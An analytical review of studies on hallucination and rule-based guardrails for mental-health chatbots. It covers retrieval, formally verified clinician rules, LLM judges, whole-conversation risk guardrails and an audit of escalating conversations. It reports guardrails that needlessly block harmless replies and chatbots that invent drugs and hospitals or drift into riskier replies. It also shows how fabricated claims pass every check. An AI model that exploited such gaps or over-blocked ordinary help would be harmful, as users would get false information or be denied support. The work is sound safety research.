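A study of chatbots that answer questions about cancer gives better counts of hallucinations. In *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025) asked six chatbots 62 questions in Japanese. Two chatbots drew on the website of Japan's national cancer information service, two on Google results, and two on no source. The service's website covered half of the questions. Clinicians counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a nonexistent name, incorrect information or an unsupported claim that could cause medical harm. In one example, the chatbots without a source recommended hospitals in Sapporo, including one that doesn't exist.

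| Model and source | Questions answered (of 62) | Answers with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, official website | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5, official website | 30 | 2 |
| GPT-4, Google results | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5, Google results | 50 | 14 |
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, no source | 62 each | 48 between them |

Using the approved source nearly eliminated fabrication but left many questions unanswered. Both chatbots that used it declined all 31 questions that the website didn't cover, as they should. GPT-4 also declined 9 questions that the website did cover, which are omissions. Without a source, the two models each gave about 38 answers that contained no hallucination, compared with 22 for GPT-4 with the official website. But users of the unrestricted chatbots had no way to tell those answers from the roughly 24 that did contain hallucinations.

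Retrieval alone didn't limit the chatbots to an approved text. For the questions outside the official website, the Google-based chatbots answered 16 with GPT-4, 6 of them with hallucinations, and 22 with GPT-3.5, 11 of them with hallucinations. The published rates of 19% and 35% are lower because they also count the questions that the chatbots declined. Among only the questions they answered, the rates were 38% and 50%, no real improvement on the 39% for the chatbots without a source. The quality of the text and how readily the chatbot declines seem to matter more than the search. All six chatbots had an instruction to say when they didn't know, but the two without a source never did.

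Retrieval also works better for some facts than for others. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (2026) describes a model that checked 213 prescriptions with and without the text of the drugs' package inserts. With the inserts, hallucinations fell from 42 to 10. Wrong doses and false indications fell from 26 to at most 2, but made-up or mistaken drug interactions fell only from 16 to 8. One insert can answer a question about a dose, but a question about an interaction may require the model to combine several inserts, and there it still seems to go beyond the text. A mental-health chatbot would face this harder kind of question if someone asked whether an antidepressant is safe with two other medicines.

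The benefit isn't guaranteed even for simpler questions. The review *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease* found one study that tested retrieval, which made the chatbot more usable but not more accurate.

### What the mental-health tests measured

Developers often assume that a chatbot's design reduces fabrication. *Development of a generative AI agent for family support* describes an agent for families of young people with anorexia, and presents retrieval from a specialist knowledge base as a strength because it reduces hallucinated content. Supporting that claim would require counting unsupported statements with and without retrieval, which the recent tests in mental health didn't do.

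Oh and colleagues came closest. They trained a small model, Gemma 4 E4B, on counselling dialogues, then gave it a knowledge base of 40 documents on coping, mental-health education and safety. They tested it on the questions Li and colleagues collected for *CounselBench*. Language models did most of the scoring, and they gave such uniformly high scores for factual consistency that the team left those scores out of the main comparison.

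On the 120 questions designed to provoke failures, the trained model failed 3 times without retrieval and 11 times when it retrieved passages for every question. Most of the increase came from failures related to therapy, but unsupported assumptions about the user also rose, from none to 2 in 20. When the model retrieved passages for 43% of the questions, the rate of these assumptions was 3 in 20. These numbers are tiny, but an approved passage about trauma could plausibly lead the model to fabricate a history of trauma for the user.

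The team's remedy is to retrieve passages only when needed. The model first drafts an answer without passages and rates from 1 to 5 how much the draft needs explanation, coping advice or detail. The program retrieves passages if the ratings are high enough, or if the message mentions a danger such as self-harm. It retrieved passages for 7.5% of the 120 questions, and the model failed 3 times, the same as with no retrieval. But most answers then come from the model's training, with no approved text to check them against.

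Other evaluations relied on overall ratings. For *coTherapist* (2026), psychologists and psychology students scored each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5, and *Reasoning Over Recall* (2026) used an AI judge. In *Tell Me* (2025), ten users rated a well-being assistant clearer with retrieval than without it (4.2 against 3.5 out of 5) but slightly less grounded (3.8 against 4.0). Users can't see whether a passage supports an answer, so they can only rate how grounded it seems.

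Retrieval can help a model classify users' messages as well as supply facts for its replies. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health* (Gupta, Surolia and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that staff at Wysa ran on six models. The program retrieved example messages that clinicians had labelled, and the models used them to sort users' messages into categories such as panic attack, trauma or no risk. Accuracy rose from 48% to 73% for GPT-4.1 nano but didn't improve for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper presents retrieval as a remedy for hallucination, but this test can't show whether it prevents fabricated content, such as an invented drug, because the models output only a category.

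*Transforming dementia caregiver support with AI-powered social robotics* defines a suitable measure, "faithfulness", as the share of claims in an answer that the retrieved text explicitly supports. This measure would catch answers that overstate the text or add details to it, but it would miss errors in the text itself. Few developers use such measures. *Overview of RAG-based and LLM-based approaches to personalization in healthcare AI applications* found that many studies aimed to reduce hallucination but relatively few reported a number for it.

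Not all designs check whether the retrieved text supports the reply. In 2025, Boit and Patil proposed MIND-SAFE in *A Prompt Engineering Framework for Large Language Model–Based Mental Health Chatbots*, but they haven't yet tested it. MIND-SAFE sends users in acute danger to emergency help before the language model is involved. For everyone else, it can retrieve verified psychological strategies or the user's own journal entries, and it filters the reply afterwards. The filter checks for compassionate language and for banned content such as information on lethal means. Unlike the first judge in CAFIbot, it doesn't compare the reply with the retrieved text, and none of the seven dimensions in the proposed evaluation counts fabricated content.

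Retrieving journal entries could help with false statements about the user, which a manual can't correct. But MIND-SAFE also keeps a profile of each user that a classifier updates with notes such as "user tends to exhibit social anxiety". If the classifier is wrong, the chatbot may later tell the user they have social anxiety when they don't, and the statement would still pass a check against the stored profile.

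## Can clinicians' rules be checked by machine before a reply is sent?

A program can check a draft reply against clinicians' rules before the user sees it, and mathematical software can show in advance that the rules work together as intended. But the program relies on a language model for facts about the conversation, and the model can get them wrong. Lyu and colleagues published the most detailed test of this approach for mental-health chatbots in October 2026. Their system altered or blocked almost nine in ten replies to a set of supposedly harmless prompts. The test measured adherence to the rules, none of which covers whether a reply is true.

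### Sixteen facts and four checks

The system uses a language model to extract facts by answering narrow questions about the user's message and the draft reply. An ordinary program then applies fixed rules to the answers, so the same answers always produce the same outcome. The language model was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that was already almost two years old.

Seven of the sixteen facts concern the user's message:

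- four crisis signals, each true or false: thoughts of or steps towards harming oneself or someone else, an acute spike in distress, a mention of lethal means, and a question about medication quantities
- the level of distress (none, mild, moderate or high)
- the level of functional impairment, on the same scale
- the context, such as self-harm or disordered eating

For each of the other nine, the extractor reports whether the reply contains a particular item: a crisis resource, a recognised crisis resource, a referral to a professional, the name of a medicine, a dose, an instruction for taking a medicine, a numeric target, approval of the harmful behaviour, or validation of the user's emotion. The program records validation but doesn't use it in any rule.

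"Recognised" here requires the reply to contain 988 or 911, the American numbers for the crisis line and the emergency services. Naming a hotline or advising the user to call a crisis line isn't enough. The program searches the text for the numbers itself and overrides the extractor's answer.

From the facts about the message, the program calculates severity:

- If any crisis signal is true, severity = crisis.
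- Otherwise, severity = the higher of distress and impairment.

A user with moderate distress and moderate impairment has moderate severity, because the two levels are not added together. The program then applies four checks.

| Check | Fails when | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis resources | Severity is crisis or the context is self-harm, and the reply contains neither 988 nor 911 | Block, with crisis resources |
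| Referral | Severity is moderate or higher, and the reply doesn't suggest a licensed professional | Keep the reply and add a referral line |
| Medication | The reply names a medicine and gives a dose or an instruction for taking it | Block |
| Non-reinforcement | The context is self-harm or disordered eating, and the reply gives a numeric target or approves of the behaviour | Block |

If several checks fail, any blocking outcome takes precedence over the referral line. If more than one blocking check fails, the one highest in the table determines the outcome.

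This order can keep the crisis number from a user in crisis. Suppose the chatbot drafts a reply that includes 988 and a dose of lithium but no referral. The referral and medication checks fail, and the program blocks the reply because of the dose. Since the crisis-resources check passed, the outcome is a plain block, and the user doesn't get the number unless the replacement message includes it. The replacement messages are still placeholders awaiting the clinicians' approval, and Lyu and colleagues didn't evaluate them.

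The conditions are also so explicit that it is easy to find where they are too loose or too strict. "Take two of them tonight" passes the medication check if the reply doesn't name the medicine. In a conversation about disordered eating, "1,200 calories is too low" fails the non-reinforcement check, even though it uses the number to argue against a target. The clinicians chose this strict reading and can change it.

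If the extractor can't determine a fact, the program uses the more cautious value. It treats an unclear crisis signal as present, unclear distress as high, an unclear context as self-harm, and an unclear referral as missing. This fail-closed policy had significant drawbacks.

### What the solver proved

Before using the rules, the team checked them with Z3, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. To prove a theorem, Z3 searches for a combination of facts that would break it. If Z3 establishes that none exists, the theorem holds for every conversation those facts can describe.

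Lyu and colleagues proved seven theorems this way. Five concern severity. For example, severity reaches crisis if and only if a crisis signal is true, and two moderate levels never combine into a higher one. The sixth states exactly when the crisis-resources check fails. The seventh establishes that disordered eating below crisis severity never triggers that check, an exception that one of the clinicians wrote.

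In a separate exercise, the team went through all 393,216 valid combinations of facts. That number is the product of 16 combinations of crisis signals, 16 combinations of distress and impairment, 4 contexts, 3 possibilities for the crisis resource (none, unrecognised or recognised) and 128 combinations of the other seven facts about the reply. This confirmed that every check can fail, that every combination leads to exactly one outcome, and that a reply passes only if no check fails.

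These results are modest, since several of the theorems nearly repeat the definitions and a computer can try every case in a set this small. The proofs are more useful when clinicians revise the rules. If an edit accidentally undoes the exception for disordered eating, the solver will find the problem within seconds.

The proofs don't cover the choice of rules, the list of recognised numbers or the text search. Under the published definitions, a reply that says "Calling 988 is a waste of time" passes the first check because it contains a recognised crisis resource. The proofs also don't show that the extractor has described the conversation correctly.

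In an earlier use of the method, *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) used Llama 3.3 70B as the extractor to describe 200 prompts and compared its answers with those of six human raters. It always agreed with the majority about whether a prompt had a fictional setting. But it marked 43 of 182 prompts as requesting step-by-step instructions when most raters did not. The questions weren't specific to mental health, so these error rates may not apply to facts such as distress.

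For eight of the 200 prompts, the model refused or offered support instead of filling in the form, so it gave no usable answer. All eight were among the 22 prompts labelled as harmful and about self-harm, where a missing answer is most serious for a mental-health guardrail. If the guardrail that Lyu and colleagues tested can't read the extractor's output, it retries once, tries to repair the formatting, and leaves the conversation out of the results if that fails. A live chatbot would need a different fallback because a user is waiting for a reply.

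Lyu and Rahmani also found that the reply can change how the model reads the prompt. They took pairs of replies to the same prompt and showed the model the prompt with each reply in turn. In 291 of 481 pairs, the model described the prompt differently the second time. They solved this by asking about the prompt separately. The mental-health guardrail asks all sixteen questions in a single request, so it may have the same weakness. A calm, reassuring reply could make a desperate message look milder than it is.

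### The rules against an LLM judge

A simpler design would give a language model the rules and ask for a verdict. Lyu and colleagues compared this design with the rule-based system on 294 conversations, each with one message and one reply. The replies came from five models, including GPT-5 nano and Grok 4 Fast. Llama 3.3 70B was both the extractor for the rule-based system and the LLM judge. The two designs reached the same outcome in 104 conversations, or 35.4%.

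| Measure | Rule-based system | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Demanded a crisis resource although the reply contained 988 or 911 | 0 of 65 | 55 of 65 |
| False alarms about crisis resources | 39 of 81 | 23 of 81 |
| Missing crisis resources overlooked | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Plainly harmless conversations blocked | 22 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Time per conversation | 14.0 seconds | 4.0 seconds |

The judge performed worst in the first row. Although it was given the rule, it wrongly flagged 55 replies that satisfied it. When the researchers used the same model as an extractor to check whether those replies contained a recognised resource, it found one in 54 of them. The model could evidently detect the number but didn't use that information when judging. Letting the judge explain its reasoning barely helped, since it still flagged 54 compliant replies.

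The rule-based system can't make this mistake because it searches for the numbers directly. The judge didn't receive the search results, so the comparison is somewhat unequal, but this explains only a small part of the disagreement. After the team removed these objections and applied the official order of outcomes to the judge's answers, agreement rose only to 41.5%.

The judge did better than the rules in the second and fourth rows. The two clinicians had labelled 94 of the messages, and by their labels, the reply in 81 of those conversations either needed no crisis resource or already had one. The rules raised a false alarm in 48.1% of these 81 conversations and the judge in 28.4%. The clinicians sometimes disagreed with each other about which messages needed a resource, so neither percentage is an exact error rate.

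The fail-closed policy explains few of the 22 harmless conversations that the rules blocked, since treating undetermined facts as absent would have changed only 2 of the 294 outcomes. The extractor must usually have given a definite answer, such as that a message showed a crisis signal, and the rules then applied that answer as intended.

The literal list of numbers probably caused many other blocks. The rules blocked 92 of 115 replies from GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout, which never wrote 988 or 911, and 74 of 179 replies from the other three models. Some of the blocked replies may have named a suitable hotline.

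However, the judge was not always more reliable than the rule-based system. It reported 106 failures of the non-reinforcement check, and the paper's first author examined 20 of them. Nineteen of those replies contained neither a numeric target nor approval of the behaviour. The other contained a target that the rule-based system had missed because the extractor overlooked it.

The rules raise false alarms, but as that last case also shows, each outcome comes with the check that decided it and the facts behind it, so a developer can see whether to correct the extractor or ask the clinicians about the rule. When the team reran both systems with some randomness in the model's answers, the rule-based outcome changed in 37 conversations and the judge's in 30. The team could trace all of the rule-based changes to particular facts, but none of the judge's. Nobody has yet tested whether these records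 help an independent reviewer find errors.

Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, found a similar trade-off outside mental health. Their guardrail also separates facts from rules, but the model gives each fact a probability instead of answering yes, no or undetermined. A rule takes effect if its conclusion is more than 50% likely. In tests with the model Phi-3, the guardrail wrongly refused or restricted 14.4% of safe requests, compared with 5.2% for an LLM judge, but it let through harmful help for only 0.5% of unsafe requests, compared with 6.0% for the judge. Another language model scored these results, so they are estimates. The mental-health rules show no sign of such a benefit, since they failed to flag missing crisis resources as many times as the judge did, but 13 cases are too few to tell.

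### The cost of caution

The 294 conversations had influenced one of the rules, so Lyu and colleagues needed new material to measure the effects of their last revision. They took 500 prompts from *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of over-refusal, which is the blocking or declining of harmless requests. A language model produced the test's prompts by rewriting harmful health prompts as harmless ones that still look suspicious. Seven guard models then screened the results, and a prompt stayed in if at least four classified it as harmless.

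Llama 3.3 70B answered each of the 500 prompts, and the team ran the same replies through the system before and after the revision. After the revision, the system blocked 80 replies (16.0%), up from 30 (6.0%), added a referral line to 364 others, and passed 56 unchanged.

In the revision, the clinicians changed some rules, for instance by requiring a crisis resource in every conversation about self-injury, even if the user isn't suicidal. The researchers also reworded the extractor's questions. Because the system stores its facts, the team could test the two changes separately. Applying the new rules to the old facts changed only one outcome, while applying the old rules to the new facts blocked 74 replies. The new questions thus caused 44 of the 50 additional blocks, and the new rules caused a net 6.

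One definition caused most of the problems. The clinicians had narrowed "acute distress" to cover despair about one's life but not, say, "I can't take it anymore" about a breakup. After that change, the extractor could no longer classify the fact as true or false in 56 conversations and left it undetermined. The fail-closed policy treated each of these cases as a crisis, so the program blocked all 56 replies.

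The narrower definition had looked like an improvement on the messages that the clinicians labelled. Specificity for crisis signals rose from 27.6% to 60.5%, so the extractor wrongly flagged far fewer non-crisis messages. Sensitivity fell from 94.4% to 83.3%, which means it missed two more of the 18 crisis messages. A team that tested only on those messages wouldn't have known about the extra blocks.

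In 359 of the 364 cases, the program added a referral line because the extractor had left distress or impairment undetermined, which the program treated as high. The extractor's instructions don't specify what to answer when a message contains no evidence of distress. If someone asks how antidepressants work, "none" and "undetermined" are both reasonable answers, but the program lets the reply through after "none" and adds a referral after "undetermined." Adding a sentence to the instructions might remove most of these referrals, but nobody has tried it.

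The team also calculated the results of two other policies. If the program had treated undetermined facts as absent, 471 replies would have passed, 5 would have received a referral line and 24 would have been blocked. If it had sent every conversation with an undetermined fact to a human, 431 of the 500 would have needed review. The clinicians nevertheless kept the cautious policy. There is no evidence that it catches any crisis the alternatives would miss, so their choice rests on the principle that a needless block is better than a missed emergency. That seems defensible when the undetermined fact is a crisis signal, but less so when it is the grade of distress in a general question.

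These prompts aren't typical of what people write to a mental-health chatbot. They cover seven categories, including health privacy and biological or chemical harm, and were designed to look dangerous. Some may actually be dangerous, since a prompt could stay in the set even if three of the seven guard models flagged it. Zhang and colleagues had people check a sample of the original harmful prompts, but relied on models to judge the rewritten ones. An ordinary user would probably see fewer interventions than these results suggest. Even so, Lyu and colleagues conclude that their system is not ready for users, which seems reasonable given that it did not intervene in 56 of 500 replies.

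### A filter without clinicians

Other developers have reported much better results with much simpler methods. In *Preventing Another Tessa*, Reddy and Reddy (2025) designed a filter to stop the kind of diet advice that the eating-disorder chatbot Tessa gave in 2023. They wrote the rules themselves and didn't verify them formally.

Their design combines a language model's verdict with word searches for phrases such as "lose weight" and for numbers followed by "calories". In the version they recommend, the model writes its answer and then adds a short verdict, in a fixed format, on whether the answer is safe. If the verdict is negative or unreadable, the program discards the answer. This policy is also fail-closed, but it applies to the whole verdict, whereas the clinicians' system applies it to each fact.

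Reddy and Reddy tested the parts on 100 prompts written by GPT-4o mini. Half were requests for diet advice, often disguised, and half were harmless. The chatbot ran on Gemma 2 2B, a very small model.

| Protection | Diet prompts blocked (of 50) |
|---|---|
| General instructions only | 2 |
| Strict safety instructions | 11 |
| Word search on the user's message | 26 |
| Answer and verdict in one request | 50 |

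The word search missed nearly half of the prompts because people can ask for diet advice without using any of the listed words, as in "what helps someone slim down". The perfect score in the last row doesn't show whether that filter also blocks harmless prompts, since a program that blocked everything would also score 50 out of 50. Reddy and Reddy planned to count how many harmless prompts each filter blocked, but they don't report the numbers. The clinicians' system shows how high such a count can be.

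Mistakes are also easier to trace in the clinicians' system, because it interprets the answer and applies the rule in separate steps. If the small model wrongly labels an answer unsafe, it gives a category such as "calorie targets", but a developer can't tell whether it misread the answer or misapplied the rule. However, the clinicians' system needs an extra request to a large model for every reply, while the combined answer and verdict took only 1.2 times as long as an unprotected reply.

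### An invented drug passes every check

Neither design addresses fabricated content. The wording of the clinicians' rules suggested that an invented drug could get through, and the published conditions confirm it. In an example derived from those conditions but not tested, a user who shows no sign of distress asks, "What do people usually take for anxiety?" The chatbot drafts the same invention as before: "Many people take Anxiolyze, which helps eight in ten of them."

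| Check | Facts that matter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis resources | No crisis signal, and the context isn't self-harm | Pass |
| Referral | Distress and impairment are both "none", so severity is below moderate | Pass |
| Medication | The reply names a medicine but gives no dose or instruction | Pass |
| Non-reinforcement | The context is neither self-harm nor disordered eating | Pass |

The user receives the reply unchanged. If the chatbot had named a real drug and quoted a correct statistic, all sixteen facts and the outcome would have been the same. No rule that clinicians build only from these facts could distinguish the two replies.

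Suppose instead that the extractor leaves distress undetermined, as it often did with the 500 prompts. The program then treats distress as high, and the referral check fails because the reply doesn't mention a professional. The program adds a line that suggests seeing a professional but keeps the sentence about Anxiolyze. The added line could help if the user asks a doctor about the drug, but it could also make the reply look more trustworthy.

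An undetermined crisis signal would block the reply, but only because the reply doesn't include 988 or 911. If the same reply ended with 988, it would reach the user with a referral line.

The medication check stops one kind of fabrication. It blocks any dose for a named medicine, whether or not the dose is correct, so it would block "Take 20 mg of Anxiolyze every morning." Clinicians could extend this approach, for example by banning all statistics, but each ban would also remove information that some users need.

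A study of general medical replies found that a reply can pass every rule and still be wrong. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* (Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran, 2026) tested a system with 15 fixed rules on 2,935 scenarios based on hospital records. With Llama 3.1 70B, none of the replies that reached the user broke a rule. An emergency physician reviewed 30 of the replies that the system had let through and rated 5 as potentially harmful, 2 of them at the highest level of severity. The errors included a misread laboratory result and an unsuitable drug. One physician's opinion of 30 replies can't establish a rate, but no rule in the system could have caught these errors.

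### What a rule against invention would need

Clinicians could add a fifth check that fails whenever a reply makes a factual claim that no approved source supports. The solver could easily evaluate this check, but supplying the inputs would be difficult. It would require an extractor that finds claims, a reference to compare them with, and a decision about how to treat claims the reference doesn't cover.

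The extractor would have to divide the sentence about Anxiolyze into at least three claims: that the drug exists, that people take it for anxiety, and that it helps 80% of them. Current systems do the later comparison well if the claims have already been extracted. *Evidence-Bound Reasoning* (2026) describes a program that checks claims about brain tumours. It identified exactly the right errors in all 6,620 test claims, including those with three errors at once. But those claims were already in a structured form. A language model has to convert free text into that form in a separate step, which the study tested only in a pilot.

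For some claims, such as drug names, a reference list is easy to obtain. *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2024) describes a check built for a model that translates Japanese reports of drug side effects into English. The check uses drug dictionaries to find the medicines in the original and the translation, and raises an alarm if a name appears in only one of them. In a sample of 20 reports, it caught every drug name the model had made up.

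The same check might well miss Anxiolyze. It recognises a medicine only if the name is in a dictionary, so it overlooked misspelled names and would have the same problem with an invented one. Comparing a translation with its original can also reveal an error if a drug name is missing, but a chatbot's answer to a general question has no original to compare. The extractor would therefore have to identify "Anxiolyze" as a supposed medicine before the program could look it up and fail to find it.

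Checking a diagnosis requires rules as well as names. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) applies the Z3 solver to reports that a model writes about medical images. The solver looks for a case where all the reported findings are true but the diagnosis is false. If one exists, the program labels the diagnosis unsupported. A similar check could catch a chatbot that infers bipolar disorder from three bad nights, if someone had translated the diagnostic criteria into logic and the extractor had described the user's symptoms correctly. Statistics are harder to check because there is no complete list of true ones.

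Someone must also decide what to do with claims that the reference doesn't address. The fact-checking instructions in *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) label claims as supported, refuted or unverifiable, and require "unverifiable" when the evidence doesn't address the claim. A claim about Anxiolyze would be unverifiable, because no approved text is likely to state that Anxiolyze doesn't exist.

If the program blocks unverifiable claims, it will stop Anxiolyze along with every true statement that the reference omits. There could be many of these, since about 60% of the treatments and resources that Flathers and colleagues found in models' replies weren't on their lists, and most of those were ordinary. Letting unverifiable claims through would let Anxiolyze through too. The schizophrenia chatbot by Waaler and colleagues allows some unsupported claims, with a warning to verify them. Clinicians would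 have to choose among these options, as they would for undetermined facts, and they would first need to see how much each one worsens replies to ordinary questions.

A reply can mislead even when every claim in it is supported, as Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*. For example, "No trial has linked this herb to suicidal thoughts" is true if nobody has ever run a trial, but many readers would conclude that researchers had tested the herb and found it safe. Chan et al. suggest using a language model to look for such misleading conclusions after the logical check, because it tends to draw the same inferences as people.

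## Do the rules hold over a whole conversation?

A chatbot can pass a check on every reply and still handle the whole conversation badly. In a 2026 test, a guardrail that reads the whole conversation brought two chatbots' responses to danger much closer to what psychologists wanted. This is evidence of better adherence, but neither this test nor the other studies of longer conversations counted invented claims, so we don't yet know whether such a guardrail also reduces fabrication.

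### What a check of one reply misses

Risk can build over several messages. For example, a user might first mention sleeping badly, then say that a neighbour has agreed to take the dog, and later thank the chatbot for everything. No message mentions suicide, but a clinician who read all three would probably ask about it. The rule-based guardrail of Lyu and colleagues checks only one message and one reply at a time, so its extractor could reasonably classify the last message as showing no crisis. The guardrail treats undetermined facts cautiously, but that wouldn't help here because the extractor would have given a definite answer. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge this gap but haven't measured it.

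*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 commentary, argues that people can get worse through compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from others even if the chatbot writes nothing overtly unsafe. A guardrail that reads every message would still miss these problems unless the user mentioned them.

Instructions can also lose their influence. A specification usually stands at the beginning of the prompt, and every turn adds text after it. A 500-word specification makes up half the text when the conversation reaches 500 words and a tenth when it reaches 4,500. The added text includes the chatbot's own replies, so a chatbot that has already given diet tips has a precedent for giving more. The schizophrenia chatbot built by Waaler and colleagues drifted into the role of diet expert in this way when its filter was off. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models' safeguards are less reliable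 in long conversations.

False statements can carry over as well. If a chatbot has invented the drug Anxiolyze and the user asks about side effects two turns later, the model will probably describe some, because the drug is now part of the conversation. A program that compared the new reply with the conversation would even find support for the name in the chatbot's earlier reply. Jung and colleagues found far more unsupported answers late in a conversation, but the likely cause was a badly chosen passage, not an earlier false answer.

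### A guardrail that reads the whole conversation

The most detailed test of a guardrail for longer conversations comes from Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*. Nine of the ten authors work for Sword Health, the company that sponsored the study, and the tenth has received an honorarium from it. Their guardrail works in three steps:

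1. A small classifier reads the new message together with all earlier ones and labels it as safe, a risk of self-harm or a risk of harm to others. The team tuned it to miss as few crises as possible, at the price of more false alarms.
2. GPT-5-chat reviews each alarm. It looks for signs of current or future danger, and dismisses figures of speech, academic questions and past events with no sign of present risk.
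3. If GPT-5-chat confirms the alarm, the program inserts a clinical protocol into the chatbot's prompt before the chatbot replies. For self-harm, the protocol tells the chatbot to acknowledge the disclosure with empathy, name the safety concern, encourage contact with a crisis line such as 988 if danger is imminent, and then keep talking with the user.

The program also keeps track of a confirmed risk so that the guidance stays active in later turns without restarting each time. This design should counter the fading of instructions over a conversation, because the protocol arrives with the message that triggers it.

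The second-step review seems worthwhile because, on single prompts from a public safety dataset, it raised specificity from 0.90 to 0.98 while lowering sensitivity by only about one percentage point. But it means a developer who uses the guardrail with an open model still depends on GPT-5-chat, unless someone tests a replacement.

To test the whole system, the team created 200 patient profiles from real posts about mental health. One language model played the patients, and either GPT-5-chat or the open model Qwen3.5-27B replied. Each conversation ran with the guardrail on until the first confirmed alarm. From that point, the team continued it twice, once with the protocol and once with the guardrail switched off. The two versions therefore had the same history until the protocol could first make a difference.

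After removing duplicates and two failed runs, the team had 662 transcripts. Five licensed psychologists marked the messages that showed risk and rated how the chatbot responded to it. At least three of them read each conversation. They didn't know that the study compared two versions, although they may have guessed some of this from the replies. The percentages below are estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences between raters.

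| Response to risk | GPT-5-chat alone | GPT-5-chat with guardrail | Qwen3.5-27B alone | Qwen3.5-27B with guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper escalation | 62.9% | 88.5% | 28.3% | 87.5% |
| Incomplete or too weak | 31.5% | 6.2% | 63.9% | 4.3% |
| No meaningful response | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Excessive | 3.9% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 8.1% |

Both models almost always reacted to danger even without the guardrail. Their usual fault was a partial response, such as mentioning a helpline and then returning to ordinary conversation too soon. The guardrail prevented most of these partial responses and brought the weaker model level with the stronger one.

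The size of the gain is uncertain, especially for GPT-5-chat, where it could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 50 percentage points. The psychologists often disagreed about what counted as proper escalation. Their agreement was 0.43 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa that works for more than two raters.

The scoring also favoured the guardrail. Raters marked replies down for lacking resources, safety steps or enough follow-up, much of which the protocol instructs the chatbot to provide. The result therefore shows mainly that both models follow a clinical protocol when a program gives it to them at the right moment. A simpler design, with the same protocol in the chatbot's prompt from the start, might do as well. The team didn't test this, so the study can't separate the benefit of the timing from the benefit of the instructions. Areias and colleagues cite earlier work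 in which more than a third of replies remained inappropriate despite such instructions, but that work used a different test.

The guardrail wrongly detected risk in about 20 of 136 safe conversations. The psychologists rated escalation only where they had found risk themselves, so the effect of these false alarms is unknown. An unneeded protocol might do little harm, since it includes an instruction to ask for clarification if a threat is ambiguous, but it might also turn an ordinary talk about a bad week into a suicide assessment.

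Nobody counted false statements, and a reply with a made-up statistic about the crisis line could still have earned the top rating for escalation.

### Why the guardrail caught 92% of conversations but 57% of messages

The guardrail had a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.85 for whole conversations, but a sensitivity of only 0.57 and a specificity of 0.96 for single messages. The sensitivities differ because one correct alarm is enough to count a conversation as detected. If a user shows risk in six messages and the guardrail flags three of them, its sensitivity is 100% for the conversation and 50% for the messages.

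Much of the gap comes from timing. The psychologists found risk in 264 of the conversations with the guardrail on.

| First alarm compared with the psychologists' first mark | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Earlier | 5 |
| Same turn | 146 |
| One turn later | 37 |
| Two or more turns later | 55 |
| No alarm | 21 |

The guardrail flagged risk late far more often than early, but the standard made this likely. A message counted as risky if at least one psychologist marked it, so the guardrail's timing was compared with that of whichever psychologist marked risk first. A single psychologist measured against the same standard would often be late too. In a quarter of the conversations where several psychologists found risk, they disagreed by more than one turn about where it began.

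Still, in 55 conversations the first alarm was delayed by at least two turns, which means at least two replies without the protocol. A message missed after the first alarm probably matters less, because the program keeps the guidance in place. For a live chatbot, the delay before the first alarm is therefore more informative than the 0.57.

Detection didn't get noticeably worse as conversations grew longer. This is encouraging because Areias and colleagues cite studies in which language models deteriorated within eight turns. But only 47 of the 400 conversations in this analysis had 19 turns or more, and none continued on another day. The simulated patients may also have been easier to interpret than real people in a crisis.

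### How concern grows, and what one better reply changes

A chatbot can do harm over a conversation even when every reply is true and looks kind. For example, a person with obsessive–compulsive disorder might ask whether a door handle is contaminated, and the chatbot might correctly answer that it is probably fine. When the relief fades, the person asks about the next handle, and the chatbot reassures them again. This repeated reassurance can help maintain the compulsion.

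Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, built an audit called SIM-VAIL to look for such patterns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played 30 kinds of user, each combining one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, with one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or getting permission for something risky. Each simulated user had three conversations of at most ten turns with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. The chatbots were general models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, and developers have since released newer ones. The audit therefore measured how general models behave, not how well a chatbot keeps to a therapy specification.

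LLM judges rated the chatbots on 13 measures of mental-health risk. The main measure scored concerning behaviour from 1 to 10. Scores tended to rise as conversations went on, most steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis. The judge rated each exchange separately for this analysis, so the later replies were themselves worse. But the simulated users were instructed to steer towards a harmful aim, and their persistence may explain some of the rise. Real users with the same condition may push less hard, or continue for much longer than ten turns.

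The researchers sorted the conversations into four patterns: those that stayed at low risk, escalated gradually, escalated early, or recovered after a bad start. Scoring only the last reply would make a conversation that recovered look much like one that had never gone wrong.

To check the judge, 27 doctors rated a sample of 375 exchanges. Their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.49, while two doctors who rated the same exchange correlated at 0.41. The judge therefore agrees with doctors about as well as they agree with each other, but both levels of agreement are fairly low. Only ten of the doctors stated a specialty, and none of those ten was a psychiatrist. The doctors rated 80% of the simulated users' messages as broadly plausible or genuine.

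Weilnhammer and colleagues then tested whether changing a single message could stop the escalation, without altering the chatbots' standing instructions. In each suitable conversation, they found the first reply that scored at least 7 for concerning behaviour and ran two experiments around it.

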